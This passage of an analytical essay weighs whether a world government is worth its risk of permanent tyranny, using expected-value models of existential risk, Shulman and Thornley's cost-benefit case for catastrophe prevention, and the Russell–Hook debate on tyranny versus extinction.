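Suppose a government removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk *x* and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fx*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *x*)/*x* for the later ones, which comes to *v*/*x*. Multiplying *fx* by *v*/*x* gives a benefit of *fv*.

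Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent to begin with. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter. Huemer's million years would be 10,000 centuries, and at a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity would have only about a one in 70,000 chance of lasting even 50 of them.

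The benefit grows the longer the protection lasts. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, a world government that removed 80 per cent of the risk would add 0.8*v* if it did so for one century, about 6.7*v* for ten centuries, and 20*v* if it did so forever. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today would still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

A very large gain requires lasting protection, and if the protection comes from a government's power over others, that power must last too. This makes lock-in more likely. A government that its members can dissolve might not survive ten centuries, but one that nobody can dissolve would preserve its mistakes along with the protection. If a world government had a 2 per cent chance each century of becoming a tyranny that nobody could remove, the overall chance would be 18 per cent over ten centuries and 64 per cent over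 fifty.

An advocate could avoid this problem if the danger were temporary. Thorstad considers a risk of 20 per cent a century that later drops to 0.1 per cent. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16*v* if the drop comes after two centuries, but only 0.4*v* if it comes after twenty. He compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

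A world government that expired after two centuries could be very valuable in the short emergency, but its founders would need evidence that the danger would pass by itself. If the risk fell only because the government was suppressing it, the risk would rise again when the government ended. Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary, since future technology will probably be more powerful than today's. Lasting protection can also come from knowledge rather than a government, since people would still know how to make a vaccine or an air filter after the agency that paid for the research had closed.

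The model may undervalue the future by giving every century the same value, because later centuries could have more people and better lives. Thorstad tries a version in which the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5*v* if the risk is 20 per cent, but about five million *v* if it is 0.02 per cent. The appeal to a vast future is therefore strongest for people who think humanity is already fairly safe, which is awkward for anyone who argues for a world government on the grounds that extinction is likely.

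### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments can justify a good deal of protection against catastrophes without settling how much future generations matter. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it counts only the Americans alive today. Their recommended package includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, research on AI safety and taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert. They expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

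Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. American regulators base the money value of saving a life on what people pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher risk. At seven million dollars a life, the low end of one department's range, the benefit is 1.27 trillion dollars. Shulman and Thornley assume the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which reduces it to 646 billion dollars. That is still well above the cost, and about four-fifths of the benefit would go to people who are already alive.

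The weakest step is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine all the worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture but gives no new reason to believe it. However, the package's benefits would still equal its cost if the true reduction were only 0.062 points.

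Shulman and Thornley reject a policy that rests on the premise that losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Such a policy could require governments to cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, and voters would vote out any government that tried it. They also worry that people who care most about the distant future might impose such burdens on everyone else if they had "imperfectly accountable power". They do not discuss world government, but a world government founded for the sake of distant generations would be an extreme case of what they fear.

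They think policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe almost as much, because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. In their example, an engineered germ has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance of ending in existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and monitoring water supplies for new germs would halve the second. Whichever measure comes first lowers the risk by half a percentage point, and the other then lowers it by only a quarter of a point. A world government that came after both could remove only the remaining quarter of the original risk.

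Cost-benefit analysis can also include people's moral commitments, measured by what they would pay to uphold them. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if each American were willing to give $5 a year for shelters that would help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. By the same reasoning, the government should count what people would pay to keep governing themselves. If each of 330 million Americans would pay $2,000 for that, the total would be $660 billion, slightly more than the benefit of the whole package.

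But the method suits vaccines much better than world government. It bases its prices on choices about small risks, such as buying a smoke alarm, and nobody has ever had to decide how much to pay to avoid a permanent tyranny.

### Is tyranny as bad as extinction?

Setting *T* at 0.6 assumed an answer to a question that Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook debated in the magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. The Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 77838* (2004) quotes a note in which Russell called it a "sharp controversy" over whether the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory. They had to make the same comparison between a terrible regime and human extinction, though they were not debating world government.

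In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) argued that extinction would be worse than communism, even if communism were as bad as its worst enemies believed, because later generations could still improve a communist world. Past tyrannies had in time been "reformed or swept away", but nobody could build anything on "a world of corpses". He accepted that dying for a good cause can be noble if the death helps the cause, but he thought a nuclear war would not help the cause of liberty, because any survivors would live under harsh rationing or among plunderers. It would also kill people in India and Africa who had wanted no part in the quarrel.

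A letter in The Spectator (1958) made a similar point more briefly: "Liberty, prosperity and all other values presuppose the existence of people." That is true, but misery also presupposes the existence of people. If most lives under a tyranny were worse than no life at all, *T* would be greater than *L*. In the top row of the table, the gain from a world government disappears once *T* reaches 1.6.

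Russell's argument depends on the tyranny eventually ending. Soviet communism did end, thirty years after he wrote. But Russell's examples come from a world of many states, so they are weaker evidence that a tyranny with no rivals would end.

Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, and warned that it might end up "both Red and Dead". He expected no nuclear war if the West was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He thought promising to disarm even if the Soviets refused would only encourage them to refuse. He also asked why people should have died fighting Hitler if the survivors were going to give in to another despotism.

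Hook was right that deciding which outcome is worse does not settle what to do. Suppose surrender makes tyranny certain, while deterrence carries a 5 per cent chance of extinction. If the loss from extinction (*L*) is 1 and the loss from tyranny (*T*) is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 from surrender and 0.05 from deterrence. So someone who thinks extinction is much worse than tyranny can still reject surrender. They can also reject a world government that slightly reduces the risk of extinction but makes tyranny much more likely.

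Russell answered that the danger accumulates. American bombers had set out towards the Soviet Union several times because radar operators had mistaken wild birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles. He thought an accidental war was not very probable in any one month but would become "almost a certainty" if the Cold War went on. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of a war would pass 60 per cent after 92 years. If every such war meant extinction, deterrence would then have been a worse bet than surrender. Much of the two men's disagreement was therefore about the probabilities.

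### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody can measure most of these probabilities, so a range for the net gain is more honest than a single figure. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is between 2 and 20 per cent, the share of that risk removed by a world government would be 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the share removed by lesser measures, and the chance of tyranny is between 1 and 25 per cent. With *L* and *T* as before, the net gain could be anywhere from −0.148 to 0.094. An advocate and a critic could each choose figures from these ranges and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The range for tyranny accounts for more than half of the spread in the net gain, so better evidence about tyranny would help more than better evidence about the threat.

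Break-even values are often more useful than estimates. Shulman and Thornley point out that their risk figures need not be accurate, because "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". For a world government, the break-even chance of tyranny is *p*(*r* − *m*)*L*/*T*, which the table shows for several combinations of values, with *T* still at 0.6 of *L*. A world government that already existed would be worth having if the chance of tyranny were lower than the figure shown.

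| Chance of catastrophe | Removes 10 points more than lesser measures | Removes 30 points more | Removes 70 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 5% | 11.7% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 70% |

People who cannot agree on the chance of tyranny may still agree on whether it is above or below one of these figures. Anyone who accepts Caplan's estimate of 25 per cent should reject a world government in seven of the nine cases. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent should accept a world government in five of the nine, leaving aside the danger of founding it.

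Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Suppose people think they are equally likely to be in the case in the third row of the first table, where a world government is worth −0.12, or the fourth, where it is worth 0.27. If they could set one up today without risk, the average gain would be 0.075. If they could first find out which case they were in, they would set one up only in the fourth, and the average gain would be 0.135. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay would lose more than 44 per cent of the gain in the fourth case, for instance because the catastrophe might come first.

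The case for waiting is much stronger if the attempt itself is dangerous. With the values for an attempt in the same two rows, acting now is worth 0.0025 on average, while waiting to find out is worth about 0.03. Acting now would be better only if the delay reduced the gain from waiting by more than about 92 per cent.

These figures assume that the answer arrives in time. Bostrom warns that the time between a danger becoming obvious to everyone and protection having to be in place "could even be negative", for example if people deny the danger or explaining it would spread dangerous knowledge. Waiting can also make a world government harder to found, because more countries may get nuclear weapons in the meantime.

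Waiting is also worthless unless people learn something in the meantime. Ten years of licensing laboratories and inspecting arsenals would give them a fairly good idea of how much lesser measures can do. They would learn much less about the chance of tyranny, because no trial short of a world government can show how one would behave with no other countries around it.
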